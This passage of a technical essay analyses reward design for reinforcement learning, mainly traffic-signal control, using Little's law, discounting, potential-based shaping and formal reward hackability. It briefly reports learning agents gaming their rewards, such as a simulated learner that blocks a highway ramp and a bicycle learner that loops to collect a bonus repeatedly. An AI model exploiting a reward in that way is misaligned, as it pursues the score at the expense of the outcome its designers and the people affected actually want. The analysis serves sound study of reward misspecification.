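The proof concerns how a reward ranks policies, and does not guarantee that a learning program will find the top-ranked policy. Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, compared rewards at a simulated junction in Greater Manchester, calibrated with three and a half months of sensor data. The program, the network and the sensor readings were the same for every reward. They trained ten controllers per reward, tested each on 100 simulated half-hours at each of three levels of traffic, and reported the results of the best one. The score was the average time vehicles stood still, in seconds.

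| Reward | 1,714 vehicles per hour | 2,117 per hour | 2,400 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, scaled by demand | 6.13 ± 0.44 | 8.22 ± 1.24 | 14.33 ± 4.97 |
| Average speed | 6.24 ± 0.39 | 8.61 ± 1.07 | 14.95 ± 3.40 |
| Queue length | 6.59 ± 0.46 | 8.97 ± 1.27 | 16.21 ± 5.07 |
| Change in queue length | 6.47 ± 0.41 | 8.96 ± 1.59 | 18.87 ± 5.07 |
| Time lost to driving below top speed | 6.79 ± 0.42 | 9.23 ± 1.15 | 15.84 ± 4.36 |
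| Stopped time | 6.64 ± 0.52 | 11.88 ± 3.39 | 26.27 ± 4.61 |
| Vehicles let through | 28.02 ± 9.36 | 51.16 ± 7.23 | 55.72 ± 7.02 |
| Standard British controller, no learning | 8.70 ± 0.62 | 14.76 ± 1.69 | 27.90 ± 6.05 |

Rewarding average speed worked slightly better than rewarding queue length at every level, though the ranges overlap and choosing the best of ten runs hides how often training fails. The controllers were to be judged on stopped time, yet in heavy traffic the controller trained on it did barely better than the one that learned nothing.

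Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggest that stopped time fits the model of states and actions less well than queue length or speed, because those describe a single moment while stopped time also depends on earlier ones. They also note that speed measurements include cars creeping forward in a jam, which a count of stopped cars leaves out.

The discount factor may offer another explanation. It is 0.8 per decision, so a reward five decisions ahead counts for only a third of its value. Extending a green light takes 0.6 seconds, while changing to another stage takes much longer. The stopped-time reward penalizes all the waiting since the last decision, so a change brings a large penalty immediately, while its benefit comes later and is discounted. A controller trained on this reward may therefore keep a light green for too long. The queue-length reward counts the cars at a single moment, so it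 does not penalize a change in this way. With such heavy discounting, neither reward meets the conditions of the proof.

A comparison of queue length with its change since the last decision is even more instructive, because here the two rewards are provably equivalent. If qₜ is the queue after decision t, the discounted sum of the changes is

Σ γ^(t−1) · (qₜ₋₁ − qₜ) = q₀ − (1 − γ) · Σ γ^(t−1) · qₜ,

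with both sums running over t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The initial queue q₀ is the same for every policy, and 1 − γ is positive, so rewarding a shrinking queue ranks all policies exactly as penalizing a long one does. The controllers trained on them nevertheless averaged 18.87 and 16.21 seconds in heavy traffic. With a spread of about 5 seconds in each case this may be luck, but nothing in the equivalence rules out a real difference, since the program receives different numbers at each step and learns from them by trial and error. (Without discounting, the changes would add up to the initial queue minus the final one, which says nothing about the waiting in between.)

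Rewarding the number of vehicles let through worked poorly because every policy that keeps up with the traffic lets through the same number over a long enough period. This reward therefore hardly distinguishes good policies from bad ones.

Average speed worked well as a reward for the Manchester controller, although no proof supported its use. The controller could choose only which of two stages to show next, and a poor choice soon left cars standing in the area where speeds were averaged. In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulator, by contrast, the learner controlled cars on a highway and raised the average speed by blocking a ramp.

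Success with a correct reward also depends on what the controller can observe. Kanis and colleagues kept the queue-length reward but gave their controller more information than LIT had. It observed waiting and approaching cars separately, and the average distance of the approaching cars. They trained it on four junctions in Hangzhou and tested it on a fifth, repeating this until each of the five had been the test junction. At the junction with the largest difference, the average travel time was 107 seconds, compared with 842 for a controller with the same reward but only LIT's information, and 613 for lights on a fixed timer. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the same pattern appeared at all five junctions. LIT's information is sufficient in theory if cars arrive at a uniform rate, but in Hangzhou they arrived in clusters.

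### Queue length or pressure

When junctions are connected, a light can shorten its own queue by sending cars into a road that is already full. "Pressure" accounts for this by subtracting the number of cars queueing on the roads out of a junction from the number queueing on the roads into it. The Max Pressure rule always gives green to the phase with the highest pressure, and the learning controllers PressLight and MPLight use pressure in their rewards. The PressLight paper reported that pressure works better than queue length.

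Zhang and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *Leveraging Queue Length and Attention Mechanisms for Enhanced Traffic Signal Control Optimization*. They trained two kinds of controller with each reward on traffic data from Jinan and Hangzhou, and the controllers observed queue lengths and the current phase whichever reward they were given. Queue length worked slightly better than pressure for their own AttentionLight and much better for CoLight, an existing design. PressLight had added pressure to both the controller's observations and its reward, which may be why the earlier comparison came out differently.

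They also proposed that pressure should help on short roads and queue length on long ones, because cars reach the next junction sooner on short roads and so affect neighbouring junctions more quickly. To test this, they compared Max Pressure with a rule that gives green to the phase with the longest queue. The longest-queue rule performed better overall in Jinan and Hangzhou, where roads are 400 to 800 metres long, and Max Pressure performed better in New York, where they are 300 metres long.

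This broadly fits the hypothesis. But their own example of a road too long for pressure is 300 metres long, which a car at 10 metres per second takes two 15-second decision periods to cover. Road length was also not the only difference, since the New York network has 196 junctions and those in the Chinese cities have 12 and 16. And they compared queue length and pressure as rewards only in the Chinese cities, where their explanation implies that queue length should do better.

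The proof by Zheng and colleagues does not justify using pressure as the reward in a road network. Pressure equals queue length at an isolated junction whose exits never fill up, but in a network, Little's law applies to the total number of vehicles on all the roads. Adding up the pressures of all junctions cancels every road between two junctions, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so total pressure does not measure total waiting. Pressure may still be the more useful signal for a light that has to act on local information, but experiments or a different theorem would have to support that.

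### Rewards in use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use several rewards for traffic lights, not just queue length. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (February 2026) lists delay, queue length, waiting time, throughput and speed among the rewards in recent work, used singly or in combination. Two of the papers it reviews, from 2024 and 2025, each add up six indicators.

Several papers use a modified form of queue length as the reward. Li, Niu and colleagues (2025) control 25 junctions with a single program. Their reward for reducing congestion gives a road no penalty when fewer than 10 cars are waiting, one point per car when 10 to 25 are waiting, and ten points per car when more than 25 are waiting. Two roads with 24 waiting cars each therefore receive a total penalty of 48 points, while one road with 26 and an empty one receive 260, although far fewer people are waiting.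 This suits an authority whose priority is preventing long queues, but optimizing the reward is no longer equivalent to minimizing average travel time.

Li and colleagues use a separate reward for travel time. On moderately congested roads, it is minus the average travel time multiplied by an estimate of the traffic flow. By Little's law, multiplying the average travel time by the actual flow would give the number of vehicles on the road. They estimate the flow from the road's capacity and the length of the green light so that random variations in traffic do not disturb the reward.

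*Single-agent Reinforcement Learning Model for Regional Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2025) reports that a reward combining congestion and total travel time cut average travel time to 63 percent of what it was under fixed timing. It does not claim that this is the minimum. *Robust Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Regional Traffic Signal Control Under Demand Fluctuations* (2025) puts congestion and total travel time into one formula, with thresholds like those of Li and colleagues and a separate weight for each road.

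Hand-set mixtures also remain common. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) combines throughput with penalties for congestion. *Adaptive traffic signal control optimization using a novel road partition* (2026) divides waiting time, speed and fuel consumption by typical maximums, then weights them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The text lists maximums of 15 metres per second for speed and 50 millilitres for fuel, but the formula uses 20 and 100, which changes the balance between the three terms. In the formula, the waiting penalty also stops increasing once waiting time reaches 200 seconds.

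*Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* also describes a fairness-based method from 2025 that counts delayed travellers, including bus passengers and pedestrians, instead of vehicles. This is compatible with the proof because it amounts to a weighted count in which a full bus counts for more than a car with one driver.

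## Which assumptions the queueing guarantee needs

The claim that a shorter queue means a shorter wait compares policies, so it needs more assumptions than Little's law does. It assumes that the policy does not affect who arrives, that every policy covers the same period, that later waiting counts as much as earlier waiting, that the average wait is what matters, that the sensor counts everyone who is delayed, and that nobody waits outside its range. Each assumption can fail in a small example, and most of these failures can be fixed.

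### Arrivals that the policy can influence

Suppose a computing service has so many servers that no job ever waits for one. Every minute it receives on average 0.5 short jobs, which take 1 minute each, and 0.05 long jobs, which take 10 minutes each. The average number of jobs present, L, is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.0. With 0.55 arrivals a minute, the average time a job spends in the system, W, is 1.0/0.55 ≈ 1.8 minutes. If the operator refuses all short jobs, L halves to 0.5, but W rises to 10 minutes because only long jobs remain, even though no job has become slower. A program rewarded only for lowering L would refuse the long jobs too, since L is lowest when the system is empty.

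Little (1961), in *A Proof for the Queuing Formula*, considered models in which some arrivals do not join the system, and offered two ways to keep the equation true. One is to let λ count only the jobs that join, which gives 0.5 = 0.05 × 10. The other is to keep λ at 0.55 and count refused jobs as staying zero minutes, which gives an average stay of 0.9 minutes. Only the second keeps λ the same under every policy and so restores the equivalence between L and W. But few operators would want the resulting objective, because it treats refusing a job as finishing it instantly.

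A better repair is to count each refused job as if it had stayed for c minutes. The adjusted count is then the number present plus c times the refusals per minute. By the weighted law H = λG, it equals the arrival rate, 0.55 jobs per minute, times the average minutes counted per job. With c = 5, refusing the short jobs raises the adjusted count from 1.0 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.0, but refusing the long ones still lowers it, to 0.5 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.75. The theorem does not determine c, and an operator who wants to serve the long jobs must set it above 10.

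A clinic that turns patients away whenever its waiting room is full has the same problem, because it can make its head count look better by removing chairs. Patients who join but leave before treatment cause a different problem. Suppose 10 patients arrive per hour and each leaves treated after 60 minutes, so L is 10. If half of them now walk out untreated after 10 minutes and the others leave treated after 40, L falls to about 4.2 and W to 25 minutes. The arrival rate has not changed and Little's law still holds, but W is no longer the time it takes to get treatment. A charge for each untreated departure helps here as well.

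Prices influence arrivals more gradually. *Efficiency-Reward Trade-Off in Queues with Dynamic Arrivals* (Qu and Varma, 2026) studies a server that can complete one job per unit of time on average. The operator sets the arrival rate λ at each queue length, for example through a price, and earns F(λ), which may stand for throughput, revenue or social welfare. Qu and Varma ask how short the average queue can be if the operator gives up at most ε of the highest attainable earnings.

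With a constant arrival rate, the average queue is at least of order 1/ε. An operator who can attract more customers than the server can handle does better by varying the rate. If the revenue function makes steady arrivals at full capacity better than any mixture of faster and slower rates, the average queue can be reduced to order 1/√ε at best. For other revenue functions, including plain throughput, the best order is log(1/ε), which the operator can reach by admitting many customers while the queue is short and few or none once it is long. At ε = 0.01 the three expressions are 100, 10 and 4.6, before constant factors. In each case queue length measures only one of the two things the operator wants, so an operator who minimized it alone would set the price too high for any customer to join.

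### A finishing time that depends on the policy

In the proof for traffic lights, Zheng and colleagues divide the summed queue by τ, the time at which the last vehicle passes the junction, and call τ a constant. It is constant within one run, but a better controller may clear the traffic sooner, which would make τ smaller.

Suppose 20 cars have to pass. Under one controller, they accumulate 100 car-steps of waiting over 50 steps, so the average queue is 2 cars and the average wait is 5 steps. Under another, they accumulate 120 car-steps over 80 steps, so the average queue is 1.5 cars and the average wait is 6 steps. The second controller has the shorter average queue despite the longer waits because its total waiting is divided by more steps. The clinic that closed later after a slow day had a lower average head count for the same reason.

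A learning program without discounting optimizes the summed queue, which ranks the two controllers correctly, so the slip does not affect the reward. It does affect comparisons of average queues. Averaging over the same period for every controller avoids the problem, as long as all the cars have left by the end of that period. Over 100 steps, the averages are 1.0 and 1.2, which is the right order.

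### Discounting

The traffic proof also sets the discount factor γ to 1, whereas most learning programs use a smaller value. Suppose one controller produces queues of 3, 3, 0 and 0 cars over four steps, and another produces 2, 2, 2 and 1. The totals are 6 and 7, so the first is better. With γ = 0.5, the discounted totals are 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 and 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.125 = 3.625, so the second looks better. The first controller has longer queues in the first two steps and shorter ones in the last two, and discounting gives the later steps less weight.

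In this example the order is correct only if γ is above about 0.802. At 0.8, the value in the Manchester experiments, the totals are 5.40 and 5.39, so the wrong controller still ranks slightly ahead. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) describes this as a general difficulty in tasks that never end. Common algorithms find different policies depending on γ, which has to exceed a critical value that varies by problem and that nobody can determine beforehand. When Zheng and colleagues set γ to 0 in one test, so that their controller ignored the future, it performed significantly worse.

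The problem disappears when γ is close enough to 1. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) cites 1962 work by David Blackwell showing that the discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ approaches the long-run average reward as γ approaches 1. For any two policies with different averages, the discounted return therefore ranks them correctly once γ is high enough. Engineers choose lower values because they make learning less noisy. *Queueing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) estimates a state's cost by adding up random costs until the network next reaches a reference state. When the network rarely revisits that state, the sums are long and accumulate random errors, which discounting limits.

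*Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) sets out a well-known argument that a constant discount factor makes no difference. If the starting state is drawn from the policy's long-run state distribution, every later state has that same distribution. Every step then has the same expected reward r̄, and the expected discounted return is r̄(1 + γ + γ² + …) = r̄/(1 − γ). This is the average reward times a positive constant, so ranking policies by discounted return gives the same order as ranking them by average reward.

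The algebra is correct, but it assumes a different starting point for each policy. At a traffic light, every policy would start with the same cars already waiting. The argument also fails if γ varies from one transition to another.

One fix is to learn the average reward directly. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents an algorithm of this kind and tests it on admitting customers to a single-server queue. Such methods suit a process that runs indefinitely. If a run stops when the last car leaves, using reward per step brings back the problem with τ. When the model is known, an analyst can instead solve the discounted problem and let γ tend to 1, as *Optimal Control of a Single Queue with Retransmissions* (2009) does for a queue with a tradeoff between delay and dropping.

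Sometimes the discount does not need to be corrected. *L = λ W* (Stidham, 1972) contains a discounted analogue of Little's law. Each minute of a patient's stay in the clinic is also a minute in the head count, so the two totals still agree if both are discounted in the same way. A discounted head count is therefore an exact proxy for discounted waiting, which suits someone who really does care less about tomorrow's waiting than today's.

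### When the average wait is the wrong objective

The equivalence covers the plain average, and a policy can achieve a good average by making one person wait a long time. Suppose a server receives a 10-minute job and, over the next two hours, 120 one-minute jobs, one every minute. If it always serves the short jobs first, none of them waits and the long job waits 120 minutes. If it serves the long job first, every short job waits 10 minutes, 1,200 minutes in total. The average queue is a tenth as long under the first schedule, which is therefore better if only the average matters.

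Designers often respond by adding waiting time to the reward. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* reports that queue length plus waiting time is the second most common reward in the research it reviews. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) uses this reward on an artificial grid of 25 junctions so that a few vehicles don't wait indefinitely. On a simulated network of Monaco, however, it uses queue length alone.

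The effect of the extra term depends on how the designer defines it. If each minute it adds up how long the jobs now in the queue have already waited, a job that waits D minutes contributes 1 + 2 + 3 and so on, or roughly D²/2 in total, so the reward penalizes squared waits. This penalty is 120²/2 = 7,200 when the long job goes last and 120 × 10²/2 = 6,000 when it goes first, so the new term favours serving the long job first. If the new term has weight a, the total penalties are 120 + 7,200a and 1,200 + 6,000a, and the reward favours serving the long job first only when a is above 0.9. The choice of a is a judgment about fairness that no theorem can settle.

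Waiting time can also be a hard reward to learn from. In *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (2026), a controller trained on waiting time alone left cars waiting 320.1 seconds on average, compared with 9.3 seconds for one trained on queues. Rewarding the change in waiting time gave the best result, 4.4 seconds.

Unequal costs need a different correction. Suppose an urgent job costs 6 per minute in the system and needs 4 minutes of service, while a routine job costs 1 per minute and needs 1 minute. Serving the routine job first gives stays of 1 and 5 minutes, a total of 6, while serving the urgent one first gives 4 and 5, a total of 9, so minimising the plain count means serving the routine job first. But the total cost is 1 × 1 + 6 × 5 = 31 with the routine job first and 6 × 4 + 1 × 5 = 29 with the urgent job first, so the urgent job should go first.

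The general principle is the cμ rule, which is to serve first the job with the highest product of c, its cost per minute, and μ, its service rate (1 divided by its service time). Putting job i ahead of job j delays j by 1/μᵢ and costs cⱼ/μᵢ, while the opposite order costs cᵢ/μⱼ. The first order costs less exactly when cᵢμᵢ is greater than cⱼμⱼ. Here the products are 6/4 = 1.5 for the urgent job and 1 for the routine one.

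Weighting each job in the count by its cost fixes this, as Maxwell showed in *On the Generality of the Equation L = λ W* (1970).

A manager who cares about very long waits might hope to read the whole distribution of stays from the distribution of the count. This is possible under the distributional form of Little's law, for which *Analysis of structured Markov processes* (2017) gives three conditions. People enter and leave one at a time and stay until served, they leave in the order in which they arrived, and later arrivals do not affect the stays of earlier ones. If arrivals also form a Poisson process, meaning that they come independently at a constant rate, the number present has the same distribution as the number of arrivals during one random stay. It follows that

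Var(N) = λE(W) + λ²Var(W),

where N is the number present. With 10 arrivals per hour, an average count of 5 and a variance of 9, the average stay is half an hour and its variance is (9 − 5)/100 = 0.04. The standard deviation is then 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes, and the manager has calculated it without timing anyone.

Because of the second condition, the result can be used to compare two staffing levels if both serve people in order of arrival, but not to decide which order of service is best. In the American bank example, the number of customers had the same distribution with one queue as with several, but the distribution of waits differed. Wolff adds that arrivals at the second of two stations in series typically do not satisfy the conditions either, which rules out applying the result to most connected roads.

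### Slow cars that the sensor does not count

Traffic queue counters commonly count a car as waiting when its speed is below 0.1 metres per second. Suppose the free-flow speed is 10 metres per second. A car that stands still for 10 seconds adds 10 to the summed queue. Another car travels at 1 metre per second for 30 seconds, covering 30 metres that would have taken 3 seconds at free-flow speed. It loses 27 seconds but adds nothing to the summed queue.

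*DenseLight* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the count with a distance. Its reward penalizes the gap between how far each car could have travelled at full speed and how far it did travel. The gap is 10 × 10 = 100 metres for the standing car and (10 − 1) × 30 = 270 metres for the creeping car. Dividing these gaps by the full speed of 10 metres per second gives exactly the cars' delays of 10 and 27 seconds.

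The equivalence proof takes one line. Added up over all cars, junctions and moments, the gap is

v_max · (total travel time) − (total distance travelled).

Each car in the simulations follows a fixed route, so the total distance is constant and a smaller gap means less travel time. The proof would fail if drivers changed route in response to the lights. It also needs every trip to end within the period, because otherwise the distance covered depends on the policy.

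Lin and colleagues trained the same controller with five rewards and left everything else unchanged. The table shows average travel times in seconds for four of their seven traffic records. "Time in network" gives a penalty for every second each car is present, moving or not. "Time loss" measures how far each car is below top speed, but only at the instant the controller makes a decision.

| Reward | Jinan, 12 junctions | Hangzhou, 16 junctions, variable traffic | New York, 48 junctions | New York, 196 junctions |
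|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance gap | 229.6 | 276.8 | 161.0 | 963 |
| Queue length | 229.8 | 293.4 | 162.4 | 1,026 |
| Time in network | 230.1 | 288.4 | 162.9 | 1,056 |
| Time loss | 233.9 | 313.2 | 161.7 | 1,049 |
| Pressure | 230.3 | 334.6 | 1,556.8 | 1,106 |

In Jinan and on the smaller New York network, the missed cars hardly matter, since the result using queue length is within 1.5 seconds of the result using the distance gap. In the other two columns, the distance gap does about 6 percent better. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so the small differences may be due to chance.

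The third row shows that performance depends on more than the sensor. Time in network corresponds to the number of cars in Little's law, so it is as valid a proxy as the distance gap, yet it did worse than the flawed queue counter on the largest network. Lin and colleagues explain that few cars can leave a junction during a 15-second phase. Most cars incur the same penalty whether they move or stand still, so this reward barely responds to what the light has just done.

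The complete DenseLight system further cut the average travel time on the largest network, to 803 seconds. Better information about location and recent traffic first saved another 10 seconds, but most of the improvement came from then letting each controller use information from distant junctions.

### Queues outside the boundary

John Little left the definition of "the system" open, so a manager can improve the numbers by moving people across its boundary. British emergency departments have had a four-hour target, and Personnel Today's *Understaffed A&E units leave patients in ambulances to cheat targets* alleged that some kept patients in ambulances outside to meet it. Ben Bradshaw, then health minister, threatened "severe action" against any hospital found doing this, but said that the vast majority met the target without doing this.

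*Delayed Hospital Handovers, and Clinical Assessment of Patients Waiting in Ambulances* (Higginson, France and Boyle, 2025), a position paper from the Royal College of Emergency Medicine, states that departments often hold ambulances outside and that patients in them face delays. A head count of only the patients indoors leaves these patients out, whatever the motive for holding them outside. If the count includes everyone from the moment their ambulance arrives, moving a patient indoors no longer changes it.

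Traffic lights constantly send cars across boundaries, because cars leaving one junction arrive at the next. Suppose 10 cars are waiting at a light that turns green 20 seconds early, which saves 200 car-seconds there. The cars reach the next light while it is still red and lose the same 200 car-seconds. If their queue also blocks five cars from a side street for 20 seconds, the network is 100 car-seconds worse off, even though the first light's reward improves.

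Koohy, Stein and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Function Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, tested local rewards in a simulation of Ingolstadt, Germany, calibrated to the city's real traffic. Every junction had its own learning controller. They compared 11 rewards with MOVA, a British commercial controller that does not learn, and repeated each test 20 times. Because normal traffic did not fill the roads, they ran a second series in which each car had a 50 percent chance of being duplicated. The table gives the average waiting time per car in seconds, with standard errors, for some of the rewards.

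| Reward | Normal traffic | 1.5 times normal |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time, scaled by the longest wait | 28.8 ± 4.5 | 174.4 ± 36.6 |
| Waiting time | 33.6 ± 5.6 | 185.5 ± 36.1 |
| Longest wait × queue length | 40.9 ± 9.4 | 117.6 ± 22.2 |
| Queue length | 66.6 ± 11.4 | 320.4 ± 25.8 |
| MOVA, no learning | 163.0 ± 6.1 | 219.6 ± 3.7 |
| Pressure | 274.8 ± 30.0 | 652.3 ± 38.3 |
| Average speed | 1,282.1 ± 43.9 | 1,380.3 ± 38.1 |

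Average speed was the best reward at the single junction in Manchester but is close to the worst here. Koohy and colleagues suspect that a controller cannot distinguish low speeds it caused from those caused by a light upstream, which is itself still learning. Rewarding short queues easily beats MOVA in normal traffic but loses to it in heavy traffic. They attribute the loss to the controller almost always favouring the busiest direction and leaving cars on the side roads standing. They also believe that rewards which include waiting time send traffic to neighbouring junctions in a more predictable pattern.

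These results do not contradict Little's law, which applies to the total of all queues in the network, because no controller in Ingolstadt received that total. The test is also weakened by the simulator leaving out cars that have not arrived when the simulation ends, so a controller that strands its slowest cars can look better than one that gets them through late. In heavy traffic, the product of longest wait and queue length appeared to do best because it had fewer bad runs. Its median was 90.5 seconds, compared with 90.9 for scaled waiting time.

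Local queue length did better in tests by Zheng and colleagues, who also gave each junction an independent controller. On a 12-junction network in one Chinese city, travel time averaged 275 seconds with their controller and 366 with the next best method. The lead was much smaller on a 16-junction network in another Chinese city, where travel time averaged 399 seconds with their controller and 419 with Webster's formula.

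The exact fix is to base every controller's reward on the total number of cars delayed anywhere in the network, including those still waiting to enter it. Each controller then affects only a small part of its own reward, and that part is hard to separate from the effects of the others. Koohy and colleagues reject a network-wide reward based on throughput partly for this reason. A single central controller avoids this problem but has too many choices, since 12 junctions with four phases each allow 4¹², or almost 17 million, combinations at every decision. Designers of large networks therefore tend to keep the local reward and give up the proof, though they can still use the network-wide total to check the result.

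## When two reward functions rank every policy alike

The proofs for queue length, DenseLight's distance gap and changes in queue length use different algebra, but they all rely on a few ways to change a reward without altering how it ranks any two policies. For decision processes with finitely many states and actions, there is a complete list of these ways.

### Scaling, constants and potentials

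Multiplying every reward by a positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the order of the policies stays the same. Adding a constant c to every reward also preserves the order if all policies collect it equally often. In a process that runs forever with a discount factor γ below 1, the constant adds c(1 + γ + γ² + …) = c/(1 − γ) to every return. In a process that always lasts T steps without discounting, it adds cT.

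Adding the same reward to every step can change the ranking if the policy influences when the run ends. One of the two traffic controllers compared earlier cleared 20 cars in 50 steps, with 100 car-steps of waiting. The other took 80 steps, with 120 car-steps of waiting. Their returns are −100 and −120. With an extra reward of 1 per step, the returns become −50 and −40. The slower controller now ranks higher because it collects the extra reward for 30 more steps.

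Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied a more flexible change, potential-based shaping. The designer picks a function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from a state s to a next state s′. Engineers use such additions to guide a learner with intermediate rewards when the original reward comes rarely. Over a whole run, they add up to

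[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

After T steps, the potential of each state between the first and the last has appeared once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term shrinks to zero as T grows if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount. If runs end after finitely many steps, the potential of the last state stays in the sum. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) therefore requires every terminal state to have a potential of zero.

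Bonuses without this structure can go wrong. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a bicycle received a bonus for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus again on every lap. With a potential that rises towards the goal and no discounting, riding away loses exactly as much bonus as riding back gains, so a full lap adds nothing. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known bugs in reward design to bonuses that do not come from a potential. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, only bonuses that come from a potential are guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that they saw that their proof extends easily to all other policies.

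If a bonus preserves the best policies for every possible original reward, it also preserves the ranking of all policies. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof. When the original reward is zero everywhere, every policy is among the best, so the bonus must give every policy the same return. Adding it to any other reward therefore shifts every policy's return by the same constant and leaves the ranking unchanged. The earlier example, in which two rewards share a best policy but rank the others differently, is consistent with this because the original reward there was fixed.

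Shaping also explains the two provably equivalent rewards in the Manchester experiments. With Φ(s) = −q(s), where q(s) is the queue in state s,

q(s) − q(s′) = −(1 − γ) · q(s′) + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)].

The first term on the right is the queue-length reward scaled by 1 − γ, and the bracket is shaping.

Skalse and Abate (2022) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards put all policies in the same order if and only if a combination of positive scaling, potential-based shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. Redistribution moves reward between the possible next states of an action without changing that action's average reward. They count adding a constant to every reward as a special case of shaping, in which every state has the same potential k and each step gains (γ − 1)k. This works for any γ below 1, but at γ = 1 the gain is zero, so constants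 then need the separate condition that all runs have the same length.

These changes at most multiply the returns by a positive number and add a constant. So if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, their returns are also the same up to a positive scale factor and a constant. The two strongest of the six senses of equivalence therefore coincide over the set of all policies. They differ only on smaller sets, such as the clinic's four arrangements, where proxy B ranked the arrangements correctly but had the wrong spacing between their returns.

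Unlike redistribution, shaping and scaling do not depend on the transition probabilities. Two rewards that differ only by shaping and scaling therefore remain equivalent when those probabilities change, for example because a doctor becomes slower or a road gets busier.

### Charging for a stay while it lasts

Shaping can also bring forward a penalty that, like the one for travel time, comes only at the end. Suppose the clinic's true reward subtracts the length of each patient's full stay, in minutes, when the patient leaves. Let the state record how long each patient present has been there so far, and let Φ(s) be minus the sum of those times.

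Consider what happens in one minute, with γ = 1. A patient who remains is a minute older at the end of it, which lowers the potential by 1. A patient who had been there h minutes and now leaves causes a charge of h + 1, but the h minutes also drop out of the sum, which raises the potential by h. The net effect is again −1. New arrivals enter with a time of zero and change nothing. Therefore

−(full stays of those who leave) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = −(number of people present).

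In the record of the clinic's first hour, Ana left at 9:25 after 20 minutes. At 9:24 she had been there for 19 minutes, Ben for 14 and Cleo for 4, so the potential was −37. At 9:25 only Ben's 15 minutes and Cleo's 5 counted, so the potential was −20. The departure charge of −20 plus the change of 17 in the potential gives −3, which is −1 for each of the three people who had been in the room.

Over the whole hour, all the potentials cancel except the first and last. Both are zero because the room was empty at 9:00 and at 10:00, so the two rewards give the same total, −80. The head count penalizes each stay minute by minute instead of on departure, which gives a learner immediate feedback.

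The two rewards rank policies alike if everyone has left by the end of the window under every policy, or if the designer adds a charge for the time that patients still present have spent so far. Otherwise, the rankings can differ. Suppose the manager stops counting at 9:45. By then, the head-count charges total 70 patient-minutes, but the departure charges total only 60 because Dev, who arrived 10 minutes earlier, has not left. Delaying Ben's departure until after 9:45 would cut the departure charges by 30 minutes, even though he would wait longer.

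Discounting also makes the two rewards rank policies differently. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 10 in the tenth minute counts as 3.9 and a penalty of 20 in the twentieth counts as 2.7, so a reward given on departure favours keeping the patient longer. The discounted head count gives a penalty of 6.5 for the shorter stay and 8.8 for the longer one, so it favours the shorter stay.

The proof needs a state that records how long each person has been there, because Φ has to be a function of the state. A head count is not enough, since three people who have just walked in have a different potential from three who have been there for an hour. Only the proof and the departure charge use these times, so a controller trained on the head count can calculate its reward without observing them.

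### A robot that cleans three rooms

A designer who cannot match the true reward exactly might settle for a proxy that never reverses it. Formally, Skalse and colleagues call two rewards R₁ and R₂ hackable if the set of policies contains π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A reward is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same return. A trivial reward never reverses another reward's ranking of two policies, so it forms an unhackable pair with any reward. The interesting question is whether two rewards can be unhackable if neither is trivial and they are not equivalent.

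Their example of a cleaning robot, which earns the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans, shows that such pairs exist in a small environment. The first four rows of the table are their examples.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Strict reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Attic alone against bedroom and kitchen: proxy 1 to 0, true 1 to 2 |
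| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Attic and bedroom against kitchen alone: proxy 2 to 1, true 2.5 to 3 |
| 5, 6, 2 | 5, 6, 0 | Bedroom alone against attic and kitchen: proxy 6 to 5, true 6 to 7 |

In the first row, the proxy can safely leave out one of the three rooms but not two. Treating unequal rooms as equal is safe until the kitchen is worth more than the other two together. Skalse and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that a designer may omit details that together matter less than any single detail the proxy includes. The last row, which is not theirs, shows that this rule can fail. The omitted kitchen is worth 2, less than either of the other rooms, but that is enough to outweigh the difference of 1 between them.

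If the omitted rooms are worth no more in total than the smallest gap between two different proxy scores, adding them can never reverse the proxy's ranking of two selections. If they are worth more, adding them sometimes will. In the first row, the gap and the omitted room are both worth 1, so adding the room can at most produce a tie. For proxies that distort values instead of omitting them, Skalse and colleagues find no simple rule, so a designer has to check that the proxy and the true reward never rank two selections of rooms in opposite order.

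### Why the middle ground disappears

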